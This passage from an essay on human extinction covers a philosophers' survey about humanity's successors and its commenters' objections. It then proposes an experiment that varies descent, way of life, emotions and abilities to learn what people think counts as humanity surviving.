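Torres has asked philosophers more directly about successors. *What Do Philosophers Think About Human Extinction?*, a post on the philosophy website Daily Nous, invited students and professors to take an anonymous survey of about fifty questions. Torres wanted to know whether extinction would be good, bad or neutral, whether it would matter if everyone chose it, and what philosophers would think if a new species of humans replaced us. Torres does not appear to have published the results.

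The comments on the post suggest the results would have been hard to interpret. One reader pointed out that "A world without humanity would, all things considered, be good" could mean either that such a world would be good in itself or that it would be better than a world with humanity. Another said he had answered "neither agree nor disagree" to many questions because nobody could know enough about the future to answer them.

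The commenters also disagreed about what survival would mean. One thought humanity would last forever if Christianity was true, since humans would have eternal life with God. Another considered "human" a biological category and doubted that life in heaven would be human life. Torres replied that most of the questions were about extinction without successors, and a few were about *Homo sapiens* turning into a new species.

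### What people value and what they should value

Even a perfect survey would not establish what makes humanity worth preserving, because people can value the wrong things. Haslam's review describes racists who compared Africans to apes and sometimes denied that they belonged to the human species. A survey in a slave-owning society might have found wide support for a definition of humanity that left out the slaves.

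One response is to give more weight to considered opinions than to first reactions. Schubert and colleagues found that people who did better on a test of resisting the first answer that comes to mind were more likely to find extinction uniquely bad. They suggest careful thought may lead people towards this view, but leave open how much of the effect is due to cognitive ability. The existential risk group had presumably thought about extinction more than anyone else in the study, and nearly all of them found it uniquely bad. But people who already held this view would have been more likely to join such a group, so the group's agreement is weak evidence that the view is right.

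Survey evidence matters more to arguments that rely on popular opinion. Finneron-Burns chose her features partly because she thinks most people value them, so a survey showing otherwise would remove one of her reasons. Finding that most people hated Shiller's proposal would not weaken his argument, since he already expects them to resist it.

### An experiment with separate features

None of these studies varies the species, way of life, emotions and abilities separately, but an experiment could. Participants would read about the population living on Earth in the year 3000. The text would say that nobody has been killed or forced into anything along the way, and that everyone alive then is conscious and contented. This would keep sympathy for victims from dominating the answers, as it seems to have done in the control version of the extinction study. The text would then vary four features:

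| Feature | Present | Absent |
|---|---|---|
| Descent | They are born to human parents. | Engineers built the first of them from artificial materials. |
| Way of life | They speak our languages, know our history and keep many of our customs. | Their languages and customs began with them. |
| Emotions | They love, grieve, laugh and feel ashamed as we do. | They enjoy life but never feel love, grief or shame. |
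| Abilities | They make discoveries, create new art and argue about what is right. | They can talk and follow customs but do none of these things. |

The people described as lacking our abilities can still talk, because a population that lost all reason would also lose its way of life. The descent feature combines ancestry with the material of the body. A follow-up could separate the two by describing people with ordinary human bodies that engineers had made without human cells.

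Four features, each either present or absent, give sixteen possible populations. Each participant would judge eight of them, saying whether humanity has survived and whether it is better or worse that this population exists than that nobody does. If a feature changed the answers to the second question but not the first, people would be treating it as value-giving rather than constitutive. Populations with only one feature present would test that feature in isolation, and those with only one missing would test the effect of removing it.

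The design would also show whether features depend on one another. Suppose 90 per cent of people say humanity has survived when a population has both human descent and our abilities, 40 per cent when it has only the descent, 30 per cent when it has only the abilities, and 10 per cent when it has neither. The abilities then add 50 percentage points if the population is descended from us, but only 20 if it isn't:

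(90 − 40) − (30 − 10) = 30

We would expect a large difference like this if many people required both features, as Finneron-Burns does. A difference of zero would be harder to interpret. If half the participants cared only about descent and the other half only about abilities, the four figures would be 100, 50, 50 and 0, and the difference would be zero even though nobody had combined the two. So the researchers would have to look at each person's answers as well as the averages.

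With 400 participants in each country, every population would get about 200 judgements, enough to estimate a percentage to within about 7 points. Another group could read about a single person who loses the same emotions or abilities, which would test whether judgements about people like Jim carry over to populations. Some participants could answer again after reading arguments for each definition, which would show whether their views are stable.

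The experiment should include countries outside the wealthy West, and the translation would need care. German, for example, has one word for the human race, *Menschheit*, and another for humaneness, *Menschlichkeit*. English speakers who read that "humanity" has survived may have both meanings in mind, but a German translator would have to choose one.
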